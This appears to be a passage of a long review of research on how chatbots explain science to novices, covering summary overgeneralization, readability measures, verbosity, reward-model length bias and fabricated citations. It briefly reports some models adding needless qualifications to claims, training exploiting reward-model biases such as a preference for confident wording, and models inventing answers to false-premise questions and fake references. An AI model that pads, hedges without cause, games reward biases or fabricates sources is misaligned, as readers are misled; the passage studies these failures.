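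Professional science writers found the same problem. SciPak, the press team for the *Science* journals, writes short summaries of new papers for reporters. In December 2023 it began testing whether ChatGPT Plus could write them, and it concluded that the chatbot did not meet its standards (Eisenstadt, 2025, *Can ChatGPT Help Science Writers?*). Abigail Eisenstadt, who led the trial, said in Grammar Girl's *What a 'Science' magazine experiment says about the future of AI* that the team ran about 64 papers through ChatGPT over a year. They used three prompts, which asked for a lay summary, a precise summary at high-school level, and a summary that followed the team's own template. The writer who had already covered each paper scored the results, and the average scores were between two and three out of five.

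One of the papers reported a correlation between higher body mass index in childhood and schizophrenia, which disappeared in adulthood. ChatGPT produced the headline "Childhood obesity increases schizophrenia risk, new study finds". Eisenstadt said in *Why Science's press team won't be using AI to write releases* (The Last Word on Nothing, 2025) that this kind of confusion came up a few times, and that an editor would have had to read the paper's methods to notice it. A novice would be much less likely to notice it.

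ChatGPT did better on review articles, in which a researcher has already interpreted a body of work. This fits Eisenstadt's view that ChatGPT could restate a text but not supply its context. Knowing this may also help novices, who can often paste in a review instead of a single new study.

The trial is weak as a measurement. The scorers knew which summary was the chatbot's and were comparing it with their own work, while people were asking whether such tools would replace them. Eisenstadt defends the choice of scorers on the grounds that only someone who knew the paper would notice that a summary had left out that the subjects were mice. The team hardly changed its prompts during the year, apart from telling ChatGPT to stop writing "groundbreaking", and the trial ended before it could include any models that reason before answering. The headline is good evidence of what the error looks like,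 but the scores can't be used to estimate how often today's models make it.

### Newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the 2025 coding on models from late 2025 or 2026. The closest test, *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026), measured how certain a text sounds instead of how broad its claims are. A model rewrote 397 one-sentence scientific findings, for instance as news for *The New York Times*, and a second model judged which version sounded more certain. The second model matched the consensus of human raters better than the average individual rater did, though the raters disagreed a good deal.

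The newer models differed in whether they more often raised or lowered certainty. In the news versions, Gemini 3.5 Flash made 50% of the findings sound more certain and about 20% less certain. Claude Opus 4.7 made 32% sound more certain and 24% less, while GPT-5.4 made 15% sound more certain and 31% less. When Belem and colleagues tested smaller models on whole abstracts instead of single sentences, increases in certainty were 3 to 11 times as common as decreases. Working from whole abstracts is closer to what chatbot users ask for, but the researchers have not yet properly checked those judgments of certainty against people's.

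Their results also cast doubt on the advice to lower the temperature. At temperature 0, every model they tried changed the certainty of findings more often, mostly because it made more of them sound too sure. The largest increase was for LLaMA 3.3 70B, which wrote broad summaries most often in the 2025 study. The two studies measure different things, so both results may be right, but a user who sets the temperature to 0 can't count on a more cautious summary. When told to preserve the original's certainty, the models raised and lowered it about equally often, but they still changed it in about 40% of rewrites.

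Models also overstate evidence when they answer questions instead of summarizing a text. *Evaluating large language models for evidence-based clinical question answering* found that GPT-5 often inflated the strength of the evidence. When asked whether an operation to fix the shoulder blade in place helps people with muscular dystrophy, it answered "yes", even though its response mentioned that there were no randomized trials. The correct answer was "no evidence".

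Some recent models often make the opposite error and claim less than the study found. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to revise 77 paragraphs from computer science papers so that they would hold up under peer review. GPT-6-astra weakened or narrowed 38% of the claims and retracted another 8%, while Claude Opus 5.5 weakened or narrowed 12% and retracted under 1%. Two doctoral students checked GPT-6-astra's changes against the full papers. They found that most of the retractions corrected real overstatements, but most of the added qualifications gave a careful reader no new information. Participants in a small follow-up found the heavily qualified versions harder to read.

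GPT-6-astra retracted claims just as often when the prompt didn't mention peer review and asked only for a scientifically accurate paragraph. In 2025, asking models to avoid inaccuracies made most models' summaries broader, so the effect of asking for accuracy may have reversed, at least in OpenAI's models and for this kind of text. When Liao and colleagues asked only for polishing, no model added such qualifications. A novice who types "summarize this study for me" doesn't ask for accuracy either, so the newer models may summarize the study with little of this caution.

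## Whether explanations suit the reader's level

An explanation can be correct and properly cautious but still useless to the person who asked for it. For example, a reader who gave up physics at sixteen might ask why wintergreen candy sparks. They know that static electricity can make a spark, so the explanation can start there. They probably don't know that some substances can turn invisible ultraviolet light into visible light, and the answer has to explain this before they can understand what the wintergreen flavouring does. The flavouring's chemical name and the wavelengths of the light would also be correct, but they wouldn't help this reader.

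*ELI-WHY* (Joshi, He and colleagues, 2025) defines an explanation as informative for a reader if it introduces a concept the reader didn't know and that concept connects with something the reader does know. Suppose someone with high-school physics asks why the sky is blue. An answer that mentions a "solar zenith angle" of 90° without defining it fails the second condition. An answer that says only that sunlight hits little bits of air and scatters fails the first. A child might learn something from that answer, though, so whether an explanation is informative depends on the reader as well as the text.

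### Missing concepts and difficult sentences

A writer can make a text easier by using shorter sentences and more common words, or by adding background the reader lacks. Asthana, Rashkin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating LLMs for Targeted Concept Simplification for Domain-Specific Texts*, examined which of these adults need. They showed annotators, most of them educated beyond high school, 900 short definitions from Wikipedia in 13 fields and asked what, if anything, made each one hard. In 52% of the cases where annotators had difficulty, they didn't understand a concept the definition mentioned. They blamed the complexity of the writing in only 11%. When asked what a tutor should change, they wanted more detail or context in 40% of cases, simpler writing in 23%, and less detail in 2%.

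The researchers then had four models, including GPT-4, rewrite definitions that contained a difficult concept. One prompt told the model to simplify the concept, and the other to explain it. One definition, for example, said that arbitrary-precision arithmetic works on numbers whose "digits of precision" depend only on how much memory the computer has. The simplified version replaced that phrase with "as many digits as needed". The explained version kept it and added that more memory allows more precise calculations. Raters found 57% of the explained Wikipedia definitions easier than the originals, compared with 30% of the simplified ones. Simplifying could also damage the meaning, as when PaLM 2, a Google model, changed "the global financial system" to "the world's money".

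The raters only judged whether a reader could understand the text, and nobody tested readers. Even when the researchers simply added a dictionary definition of the difficult concept, raters judged the result understandable to someone new to the concept 79% of the time, compared with 82% for GPT-4's explanations. But they found the dictionary version easier than the original only 31% of the time, compared with 75% for GPT-4's. Explaining the concept in any form seems to provide much of the benefit, and a good model makes the result more pleasant to read.

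### What a readability formula measures

Researchers often judge plain-language writing by formulas that take no account of concepts. The most popular is the Flesch-Kincaid grade, which estimates how many years of American schooling a text requires:

grade = 0.39 × (words / sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables / words) − 15.59

"Each quark has a spin of one half" has eight words and eight syllables, so its Flesch-Kincaid grade is 3.12 + 11.8 − 15.59 = −0.67, below first grade. "Refrigerators need electricity to keep food cold" has seven words and 15 syllables, so its grade is 2.73 + 25.29 − 15.59 = 12.43, the end of high school. Yet most six-year-olds could follow the sentence about refrigerators, and few adults could explain the one about quarks. These extremes partly average out over whole passages, which is how people normally use the formula. But short technical words and acronyms still lower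 the grade, whether or not the text explains them.

*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cachola, Khashabi and Dredze, 2025) compared eight readability formulas with people's ratings of 60 science summaries. The Flesch-Kincaid grade had a correlation of only 0.16 with the ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The best formula, Dale-Chall, which checks words against a list of familiar ones, reached 0.37. Llama 3.3 70B, which the researchers told to use its own judgment, reached 0.56. One children's summary about generating electricity with artificial leaves scored grade 16.5, while a medical abstract about serum levels of "GCDC" in jaundice patients scored grade 10. The 60 summaries cover only ten papers, so the exact correlations are uncertain. But Asthana and colleagues also found almost no correlation (0.04) between a related Flesch score and whether raters thought a newcomer could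 understand a definition.

The choice of formula can even reverse a comparison between models and people. Githinji, Melliou and colleagues (2025), in *An Architectural Advantage of the Instruction-Tuned LLM in Containing the Readability-Accuracy Tension*, had two open models simplify biomedical abstracts and compared the results with versions by human experts:

| Simplified biomedical abstracts | Human experts | Mistral Small 3 | Qwen2.5 |
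|---|---|---|---|
| Flesch-Kincaid grade | 12.7 | 11.8 | 11.5 |
| Dale-Chall score (lower is easier) | 9.4 | 12.3 | 12.4 |
| Words per sentence | 23.4 | 20.5 | 20.2 |
| Length compared with the original | +9% | −17% | −15% |
| Similarity to the original (0 to 1) | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.89 |

The models scored better than the experts on Flesch-Kincaid but worse on Dale-Chall, plausibly because the models mostly shortened sentences, while the experts used more familiar words and added explanations. Qwen2.5 had the lowest Flesch-Kincaid grade, and its text was the least similar to the original. That fits the common worry that making a text more readable makes it less accurate, but the difference is small. The similarity score is a weak test of accuracy, because a text could reverse one important claim and still score almost as high.

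A more direct measure is to ask readers the same questions before and after they read, as *KnowledgeGain* (Soós, Jiang and Wu, 2026) did with 30 science and engineering undergraduates and 30 research topics. The students' median score rose from below 20% to about 80% after they read news articles by professional writers, and to about 78% after they read the papers' own abstracts. The gains did not differ significantly. Plainer writing made little difference here, but the readers were science students and the researchers based the questions on the abstracts.

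Soós and colleagues also used a language model as a stand-in for the reader. When they only told it to act like a student, it got far more questions right than the students did and never chose "I do not know". Its answers came closer to those of real readers only after they had it answer from a short memory of the text and state how likely each answer was. This is some reason to doubt that a chatbot can identify by default which parts of its explanation a novice won't follow.

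### Writing for a stated level

People can ask for an explanation at a certain level. To test how well this works, Joshi and colleagues collected 13,392 "why" questions, such as why leaves change color in the fall, and had GPT-4 (the June 2023 version) answer each one for people with an elementary, high-school or graduate education. For 400 of the questions, raters playing the role of educators judged which level each explanation suited, without knowing the intended level. The majority of raters picked the intended level for about 50% of the explanations, compared with 33% expected from guessing. For 40 of the questions, the researchers also picked explanations from websites, and these matched the intended level 79% of the time.

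GPT-4's elementary explanations averaged 4.6 sentences and its graduate ones 8.5, and the share of uncommon words rose with each level. But raters thought most of the explanations suited high school, which is also roughly the level at which GPT-4 wrote when the prompt didn't mention one.

In a second experiment, participants from each educational background judged whether explanations met the two conditions above for them personally. They found explanations from websites informative about 20% more often than GPT-4's. Physics graduates fared worst with GPT-4, getting an explanation that was both informative and written for their level for only 19% of the questions. This is partly because physicists have little left to learn about the everyday questions asked, though explanations from websites still did better with them than GPT-4's.

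The comparison somewhat favours the websites, because the researchers chose those explanations with the target level in mind. Education is also a poor guide to what someone knows about a particular subject. A surgeon has a graduate degree but would be badly served by a graduate-level explanation of monetary policy.

Panigrahi and August (2026), in *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose*, tested newer models and let readers adjust the level themselves. Sixteen people, mostly researchers, explored topics outside their fields using a chatbot with a five-setting slider. Thirteen liked the flexibility, and thirteen found that an ordinary chat version gave answers at inconsistent levels. Seven ended up describing the level they wanted in follow-up messages. When participants turned the slider down, all 16 wanted less jargon, and most wanted less information and shorter text. But ten said the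 settings should differ more from one another.

The researchers then gave several models 98 research questions with expert-written answers, and had them write five versions of each answer for audiences ranging from a college student to a senior researcher. They checked whether the share of unfamiliar words rose with each more advanced audience. It did for 46% of the questions with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in its reasoning mode, the best result, and for 5% with GPT-5.1.

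These figures understate how well the models adapt to novices. A question counted as a failure if any of its four steps was wrong, and most of the wrong steps came at the upper levels, such as between a postdoctoral researcher and a senior one. When the audiences ranged from a child to an expert, GPT-5.1 used a larger share of unfamiliar words for a teenager than for a child every time, and a larger share for a college student than for a teenager 96% of the time. So models from late 2025 reliably use simpler words for less advanced readers. But the test counted only words and facts, so it doesn't show whether the simpler versions supplied the concepts those readers lacked.

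### What simplification gains and loses

Models do well at making difficult text easier to understand. The largest experiment on this is Google's *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues, 2025), which randomly assigned 4,563 adults to read either original excerpts from fields they had not studied or versions simplified by Gemini 1.5 Flash. Readers then answered two multiple-choice questions about each excerpt. Those who read the simplified text got 48.2% right, compared with 44.3% for the original. The gain was 14.6 percentage points for biomedical articles and between 3 and 6 points for finance, law and computing. The overall gain was about the same when readers couldn't look back at the text.

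This is good evidence because it measured comprehension in so many people. But readers of the simplified text still got more than half of the questions wrong. The prompt was also nothing like what a novice would type. Other models had refined it over 824 rounds, scoring each simplified text on readability and on whether it kept every claim in the original.

An ordinary prompt can also produce a version that readers prefer. In *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries*, Im and Färber (2026) asked GPT-4o-mini to simplify expert-written summaries of computer science papers. Readers trained in other sciences and in engineering found the model's version easier to understand in 73 of 92 judgments and simpler in 70, though the study did not test their understanding. They often saw no difference in how natural the English sounded.

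Some of the changes make the text less precise. One paper adds "latent variables" to a model of grammar, and GPT-4o-mini called them "hidden elements". That phrase is too vague to convey that a latent variable is a quantity researchers can't observe directly and have to infer from data. Readers also can't usefully search for "hidden elements", and they won't recognize latent variables when another article mentions them. Keeping the term and explaining it where it appears would avoid both problems, and this is roughly what the annotators in the Wikipedia study wanted. Explaining the term matters because Cruz and Lombrozo found that jargon alone can make an empty explanation more satisfying.

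Im and Färber had computer scientists edit 47 of the summaries, partly to restore such terms. In one summary, the editors changed "computer-based dictionary" back to "computational lexicon" but left "verb subcategorization information" unexplained, so the edited version may be nearly as hard for outsiders as the original. No outside readers judged the edited versions.

Readers who know less about a topic gain more from simplification. *Know Your Audience* (August, Lo and colleagues, 2024) compared sentences from ten papers with a science writer's summaries of those papers at two levels of difficulty. On a five-point scale, people who had never heard of a topic rated the simplest version 1.5 points easier to read than the paper's own sentences. The participants most familiar with a topic found all the versions about equally easy, and they skipped more sections of the simplest one. Across this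 experiment and two similar ones with model-written summaries, people most often skipped the section on a paper's limitations.

The experiments with model-written summaries also show that a novice who wants all of the details in plain language has to accept a long answer. When GPT-3 could leave details out, its simplest summaries averaged 259 words. When GPT-3.5 had to explain the details, its simplest summaries averaged about 1,000 words, twice as many as the sentences from the papers contained.

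### Analogies

An analogy can quickly supply a missing concept by comparing it with something the reader already knows, but it can also introduce errors, because no comparison fits in every respect. In *Unlocking Scientific Concepts*, Shao, Yuan and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write three analogies for each of ten concepts from high-school physics and biology. Of the 30 analogies, 16 were correct. Adding rules to the prompt about the errors they had found did not raise that number. When the model picked the best of the three analogies for each concept, six of its ten choices were correct.

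The researchers then tested first-year students at a Chinese high school on four concepts they hadn't yet learned. Of the 44 students with valid tests, half received textbook explanations and half received the same explanations with analogies from GPT-4o. The students given analogies were significantly more confident in both biology and physics, but significantly more accurate only in biology. For wave-particle duality, the analogy increased confidence but didn't significantly change accuracy.

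The students attributed the difference between the subjects to the physics explanations, which they said were short enough to understand without help. But both biology analogies were also correct, while the researchers had knowingly included an incorrect one for nuclear fission and fusion. The study had too few students and concepts to separate the effect of length from that of analogy quality.

Even a correct analogy could mislead by leaving something out. The textbook said that B cells recognize foreign substances and that plasma cells release antibodies against them, but the analogy covered only the antibodies. On one question, students with the analogy scored 27 percentage points lower than students without it, and their wrong answers suggest that some thought plasma cells recognize the foreign substances. A physics teacher who reviewed the analogies advised using them for only part of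 a concept, because forcing a comparison to cover every feature leads to errors.

Two of the four students interviewed from the analogy group said they read the analogy first and didn't go back to the textbook if the answer already seemed clear. People learning from a chatbot often don't have a textbook to consult.

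## Why answers run long, and what the length does

An explanation that keeps all the details and puts them in plain language has to be long, but chatbots also write at length when one word would do. Asked for the largest planet in the solar system, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered "Jupiter". DeepSeek-V3.2 added accurate details about Jupiter's diameter (in two units), its mass, its composition and the minimum age of its best-known storm, then repeated that Jupiter was the largest.

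### How much of an answer is surplus

The Jupiter question comes from YapBench, a benchmark of 304 prompts that need only a short answer. Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, wrote the shortest answer to each prompt that was still correct, clear and sufficient. They then counted how many characters a model's response ran beyond it:

excess = max(0, length of response − length of shortest sufficient answer)

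"Who wrote *1984*?" can be answered in 13 characters ("George Orwell"), so a 113-character response has an excess of 100. The prompts fall into three groups: factual questions, requests for one line of code, and messages too vague to answer, such as "help". A model's overall score is the average of its median excess in each group.

Borisov and colleagues tested 76 models around the end of 2025. The briefest was GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, with a score of 23 excess characters. GPT-5.2 came ninth with 87, about one extra sentence, and the wordiest models wrote far more. Newer models tended to be wordier, but the correlation with release date was only 0.21, so age explains about 4% of the variation in wordiness. Capable models can evidently be brief, since GPT-5 had the smallest excess of any model on the factual questions, at 8.5 characters.

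YapBench covers only prompts where a short answer is clearly best, so it doesn't show how much of a five-paragraph explanation of sparking candy is unnecessary. Poddar, Koley and colleagues (2025) tested a wider range of questions in *Brevity is the soul of sustainability*. They gave 12 models five sets of mostly factual questions and compared the answers with reference answers, most of them written by people. On questions from Google searches, GPT-4o-mini's answers averaged 142 tokens, while the reference answers averaged 27.

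They also marked up 500 answers by hand to see what the text consisted of. This table uses invented examples for the question "Which gas in the air glows when candy sparks?"

| Content | Share of text | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal answer | 42% | "Nitrogen." |
| Additional helpful information | 21% | "It makes up about 78% of air." |
| Irrelevant text | 18% | "Candy sales peak in October." |
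| Reasoning or explanation | 11.5% | "Crushing sugar separates charge, and the discharge excites the gas." |
| Conversational additions | 5% | "Let me know if you have more questions!" |
| Repetition | about 2% | "So the gas that glows is nitrogen." |

The share of irrelevant text is probably lower today. Much of it came from Microsoft's small Phi-3 models and Meta's Llama 3 family, some of which generated more than a thousand tokens for questions that needed fewer than ten.

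Poddar and colleagues were studying how to save energy, so they counted everything beyond the minimal answer as excess. But a novice who asks why candy sparks wants the reasoning, and may lack background that some of the additional information provides. For this reader, the irrelevant text, conversational additions and repetition are clearly waste, and together they made up about a quarter of the text.

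### How training rewards length

Preference training is part of the reason answers run long, because a reward model learns its scores from judges' choices. Suppose judges slightly favour longer answers, and the reward model learns to add 0.002 points per word to its score for quality. If two accounts of sparking candy are equally good, but one has 460 words and the other has 150, the longer one scores 310 × 0.002 = 0.62 points higher. The formula that links scores to choices then gives 1 / (1 + e^−0.62), which means judges are predicted to choose the longer account about 65% of the time.

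That is a mild preference, but training can turn it into a near certainty. Developers adjust the chatbot to get higher scores, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the model they started with. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the standard formula for where this ends up:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(*r*/β)

Here *r* is the answer's score and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the original model wrote the long account once for every nine times it wrote the short one. If β is 0.1, a lead of 0.62 points multiplies those odds by e^6.2, or about 490, and the chatbot writes the long account 98% of the time. If β is 1, the odds less than double, and the long account's share rises from 10% to 17%. Lamparth and colleagues used a β of 0.02 in their experiment, but the effect also depends on the scale of the scores.

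Early evidence suggested that length accounted for much of the improvement from preference training. In 2024, Singhal and colleagues trained chatbots with a reward based only on length. According to DatologyAI's *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), this reproduced most of the apparent improvement over models that had learned only from example conversations. Part of that improvement may not have been real, since judges who like long answers will report progress when answers get longer. Automatic judges seem especially prone to this. DatologyAI also cites a finding that correcting one automatic ranking of chatbots for length raised its agreement with a ranking based on people's votes from 0.94 to 0.98.

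Developers have since tried to remove the bias, and some have overcorrected. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five openly available reward models on school mathematics. Each problem had a wrong answer averaging 184 words, a right answer averaging 171, and a padded version of the right answer averaging 477. An unbiased reward model would prefer the right answer to the wrong one just as often when the right answer was padded.

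None of the five reward models ignored length. The oldest, from 2023, could not distinguish correct answers from wrong ones at their ordinary length, but it often chose the correct answer when that answer was padded. Several newer models had the opposite bias. Their developers had chosen training data to remove the preference for long answers, and these models scored long answers lower, sometimes enough to prefer a short wrong answer to a long correct one. A small model wrote the padding, so the padded answers may also have been worse in other ways. The reward models behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are not public, so this test can't show whether they favor long or short answers.

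Penalizing length directly can also have side effects. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model with a reward that dropped by 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens. The answers became shorter, but the model also expressed more confidence and got fewer open-ended trivia questions right, while its score on multiple-choice questions stayed the same. When the researchers ran the same training without the penalty, neither confidence nor accuracy changed, so the penalty seems to be the cause.

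They explain that reward models have several biases at once, and when longer answers stop scoring higher, training exploits another bias. A preference for confident wording is a likely candidate. Fein and colleagues tested five reward models and found them 22.6% less accurate on average at picking a right answer over a wrong one when the right answer began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". A short answer with its doubts removed could be worse for a novice than a wordy one. Lamparth and colleagues experimented on only one model, with 3 billion parameters, and nobody has shown that the same thing happens in large commercial chatbots. But they also reviewed 30 published attempts to correct biases of this kind, and none reported enough evidence to rule out a shift to another bias.

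### Longer answers when the model is unsure

Models also tend to write more when they are less certain of the answer, which researchers call verbosity compensation. A model asked who first measured the sparks from a particular mineral may give only the name if it learned it in training. Otherwise, it may write a paragraph about the history of the field that doesn't quite answer the question.

Zhang and colleagues (2025), as summarized by Borisov and colleagues, found that models often used more words than they needed even when prompted to be concise. On some tasks, GPT-4 did so about half the time. The wordy answers were less often correct, and they were more common when the model had given low probabilities to its own tokens, a sign of uncertainty.

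A hard question can make an answer both longer and more likely to be wrong, so the extra words don't necessarily cause the mistakes. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) offers some evidence on this from mathematics problems, where wrong answers were generally much longer than right ones. Training models to prefer shorter responses cut the average length by 30% to 60%, mostly by shortening the wrong answers. Accuracy fluctuated but stayed at roughly the same level, when it should have risen noticeably if the extra text had been causing many of the mistakes.

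A novice can't easily use length as a warning sign, because a chatbot that writes five paragraphs about everything does so when it is right too. A long answer is more suspicious when the question calls for a short one, such as a name or a date, but even then it can be right, as DeepSeek's long answer about Jupiter was.

### What happens when the prompt asks for brevity

Models shorten their answers when told to. Poddar and colleagues found that adding "Answer briefly" to a question cut the length by about 38% on average, and "Only provide the minimal answer" cut it by about 60%. An exact length is harder to get. *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?* (2026) tested three small models and found that they missed the requested length by more as the texts got longer, though larger models may well do better.

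The instruction can change what an answer claims as well as its length. Poddar and colleagues give the example of a user asking how to connect an iPhone to an LG television. Google's Gemma-2-9B recommended AirPlay when told to give only the minimal answer, but when told to answer briefly, it began with turning on Miracast, which iPhones don't support. The study's quality measure would not reliably detect this error, because it counts words shared with a reference answer. That score tends to rise when surplus text is cut, whether or not the remaining text is right.

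Researchers disagree about whether brevity makes answers more or less accurate. The strongest claim in its favour comes from *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026). Hakim gave 31 models 1,485 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and reading, and picked out the 115 on which small models did better than large ones. Hakim then gave those 115 to four larger models again and asked for short answers, such as a solution in under 50 words. Their accuracy rose 26.3 points, from 40.2% to 66.5%, while three small models lost about 3 points. Hakim concludes that large models make mistakes because they write too much.

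The gain is real on those problems, but it is weak evidence that brevity helps in general. Hakim chose the problems because large models had failed on them, so almost any change to the prompt would probably have fixed some of the failures. The 115 problems are also only 7.7% of the total, and Hakim didn't test the others. If brevity changed nothing on the others, the gain over the whole set would be about 2 points.

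The short prompts also told the models how to format the answer. In the multiple-choice tests, the ordinary prompt was just the question followed by "Answer:", and the grading program marked a response wrong if it couldn't find a clear choice of letter. The short prompt asked for "just the letter and ONE sentence explanation". Some of the gain may come from answers that were easier to grade, although Hakim checked 200 responses by hand and found the program had read 98.5% of them correctly.

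The reading test fits this explanation. It was the only test where the ordinary prompt already specified the form of the answer ("Yes" or "No"), and the only one where large models did not catch up at all. Its short prompt allowed more text than the ordinary one, since it also asked for a reason. Hakim's own explanation is that reading problems require the model to combine several sentences, so elaboration helps.

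The best evidence against asking for brevity comes from *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025), a set of safety tests by the company Giskard. Its questions came from reliable sources and also from satirical websites and misleading forum posts, so some assumed things that weren't true. One asked which country planned to send elite units to secure French institutions if the party Rassemblement National won the elections. There was no such plan, but one model answered Italy and described a confidential agreement between the two governments.

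The researchers used a system prompt, the text that a developer places ahead of the user's message, to give models either a neutral instruction or one such as "Answer the question briefly". Of 17 models, 11 were significantly worse at resisting misinformation when told to be brief, with drops of up to 20%. Dora (2025), in *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers*, attributes this to the length of a rebuttal, which has to point out the false assumption, explain the mistake and supply the correct information, whereas a made-up answer can be one word.

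That is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it, and a correction such as "there is no such plan" is also very short. The instruction "answer in a few words" may instead imply that a direct answer exists. A somewhat higher word limit would fix a lack of room, but if the problem is what the instruction implies, it would help more to tell the model that the question itself may be mistaken.

*The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026), a study by the Open Data Institute and its collaborators, offers weaker evidence that brevity does harm. The researchers generated 22,066 questions about British government services, with reference answers based on the government's website, and ran about a third of them on most models. On average, the models' answers contained 5 to 17 more claims than the reference answers. The researchers added three example answers to the prompt,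 in the style of the reference answers, but didn't tell the models to be brief. The average score then fell for six of the 11 models and rose for five.

The score makes this hard to interpret, because it combines two things:

score = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

*P* is the share of the model's claims that the reference answer supports. *R* is the number of supported claims divided by the number of facts in the reference answer, up to a maximum of 1. Suppose the reference answer has ten facts. A model that makes five claims, all supported, has a *P* of 1 and an *R* of 0.5, and scores 0.67. A model that makes 16 claims, of which 12 are supported, scores higher, at 0.86, even though it makes four unsupported claims.

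The published averages are about what such a score would produce. For nine of the 11 models, the score rose or fell with the number of claims after the models saw the examples. This could happen even if the individual claims were just as accurate as before. The study does show that shorter answers can leave out facts that people need, which matters to someone applying for a benefit.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies used different tasks. A multiple-choice problem has one right answer, and extra text can only help the model reach it or get in the way. A question with a false premise has no direct answer, so the model has to challenge the premise instead of answering as asked. A question about a benefit may have ten relevant facts, and a short answer has to omit some of them. None of these studies tested explanations of science for novices, which can have all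 three features. A user who knows that a question is sound and has a short answer can probably ask for brevity at little risk, but novices are often the least able to tell whether a question is sound.

### More claims, more errors

A longer answer usually makes more claims, and each one is another chance to be wrong. If every claim has the same probability *e* of being false, and errors are independent, the chance that an answer with *n* claims has at least one error is

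1 − (1 − *e*)^*n*

If each claim independently has a 2% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is 18% in an answer with 10 claims and 55% in an answer with 40.

| Error rate per claim | 10 claims | 20 claims | 40 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 18% | 33% |
| 2% | 18% | 33% | 55% |
| 5% | 40% | 64% | 87% |

The top row is close to the rate OpenAI reported for GPT-5-thinking with web browsing on well-documented topics. Even with 99% of claims accurate, a novice who reads a long answer of 40 claims has about a one in three chance of reading something false.

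Real errors are not independent. A model that has the mechanism wrong may make five false claims about it in a row, so fewer answers contain an error than independence would predict, but those that do contain several. The error rate may also differ between the core of an answer and its additions. Adding the year of a little-known experiment is much riskier than adding the diameter of Jupiter, which is widely published. An answer with one false claim among 40 may still teach more than an answer with ten true ones, if the false claim is a minor detail.

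The harm depends partly on whether readers notice. Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, gave 24 professionals 15 exercises in logical reasoning, each with an answer from GPT-5, and asked whether the answer was correct. In seven of them, the researchers had changed the conclusion so that it was wrong but left the reasoning before it intact. The answers ran from 42 to 150 words, and the researchers sorted them into three groups by length:

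| Length of answer | Wrong answers caught (95% interval) | Right answers accepted (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 25% (13–42%) | 72% (53–85%) |
| Medium | 54% (36–71%) | 81% (72–88%) |
| Long | 31% (17–49%) | 80% (54–93%) |

The medium answers did best, but this is weak evidence for an ideal length. There were only seven wrong answers across the three groups, so one unusually easy exercise could produce the whole difference. The intervals are also wide and overlap. Even the "long" answers would be short for a chatbot. The exercises were about logic, so a participant could catch the error by comparing the conclusion with the reasoning above it. A novice reading about wave-particle duality can't catch an error that way if the reasoning is wrong too.

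The more robust result is that people missed many errors at every length. Even at the medium length, participants accepted nearly half of the wrong answers, although the researchers had asked them to look for mistakes and the contradiction was visible in the text. Some participants noticed that the conclusion didn't match the reasoning but generally accepted the answer anyway. Longer explanations also tend to make readers more confident, and they may contain more citations but not better ones.

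Still, a novice who asks only for a shorter answer may lose information they need. If someone asks which radioactive ingredient makes wintergreen candy spark, "None" is correct but doesn't explain where the light comes from. Two more sentences about static electricity and the flavouring would explain it. A tight word limit may also lead a model to write a generic claim such as "norvelin relieves knee pain" instead of stating the limits of the trial. Cutting the greeting, the repetition and the offer of further help would shorten the answer without removing anything the reader needs.

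## References that do not exist

A reader who can't judge an explanation can ask for its sources, but a chatbot answering from memory may fabricate some of them.

### How a model writes a reference

If the reader with the wintergreen candy asks for a paper about it, the model might start with the surname of a chemist who has published on light from crystals. The next tokens have to fit that name, so the title probably contains "triboluminescence". The journal has to fit the title, and the year has to fit the author and the journal. The DOI, a code that identifies a publication, comes last. It starts with a number for the publisher, which the model can often get right, but the rest may follow no pattern, like the birthdays in Kalai and colleagues' theorem.

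A famous paper is cited in nearly the same form in thousands of reference lists in the training text, so each correct part of the reference makes the next correct part very likely. An obscure paper may appear in only two or three lists, so several continuations are about equally plausible at every step. The model may combine one paper's author, most of a second paper's title and a third paper's journal. The result is hard to spot as false because each part is real or nearly so.

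The computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac came across a reference of this kind (Nature, 2026). Its title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021 and never formally published, but the reference listed *Nature* as the journal, and its DOI did not lead to the preprint.

Suppose a model gets each of a reference's five fields (author, title, journal, year and DOI) right 90% of the time. If the errors are independent, the whole reference will be right about 59% of the time (0.9⁵).

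Real errors tend to cluster, though, as they do among the claims in a long answer. A model tends to get every detail right for a paper it has memorized and several wrong for one it hasn't. If half of the references are to famous papers, with each field right 99% of the time, and half are to obscure ones, with each field right 81% of the time, the average accuracy per field is still 90%, but about 65% of the references are fully correct. If errors always occurred together, 90% of the references would be fully correct.

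Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, measured this clustering. They gave three models with web search the titles and first authors of 931 papers and asked for each paper's entry in BibTeX, a format that reference software can read. The models got 83.6% of the details right and 50.9% of the entries fully right. If errors were independent, only about 23% of the entries would have been. When the journal or conference was wrong, the DOI was also wrong 98% of the time.

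The five-field calculation also gives all errors equal weight. A reader can usually find a paper despite a wrong year, but may not be able to find it if the title is wrong.

### When the model recognizes the author

A model could decline to name a paper it doesn't remember. Anthropic's 2025 study *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* suggests one reason why models sometimes don't decline. The researchers traced the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, as it answered questions. They found that it declined by default, but that patterns of activity that responded to familiar names suppressed this default.

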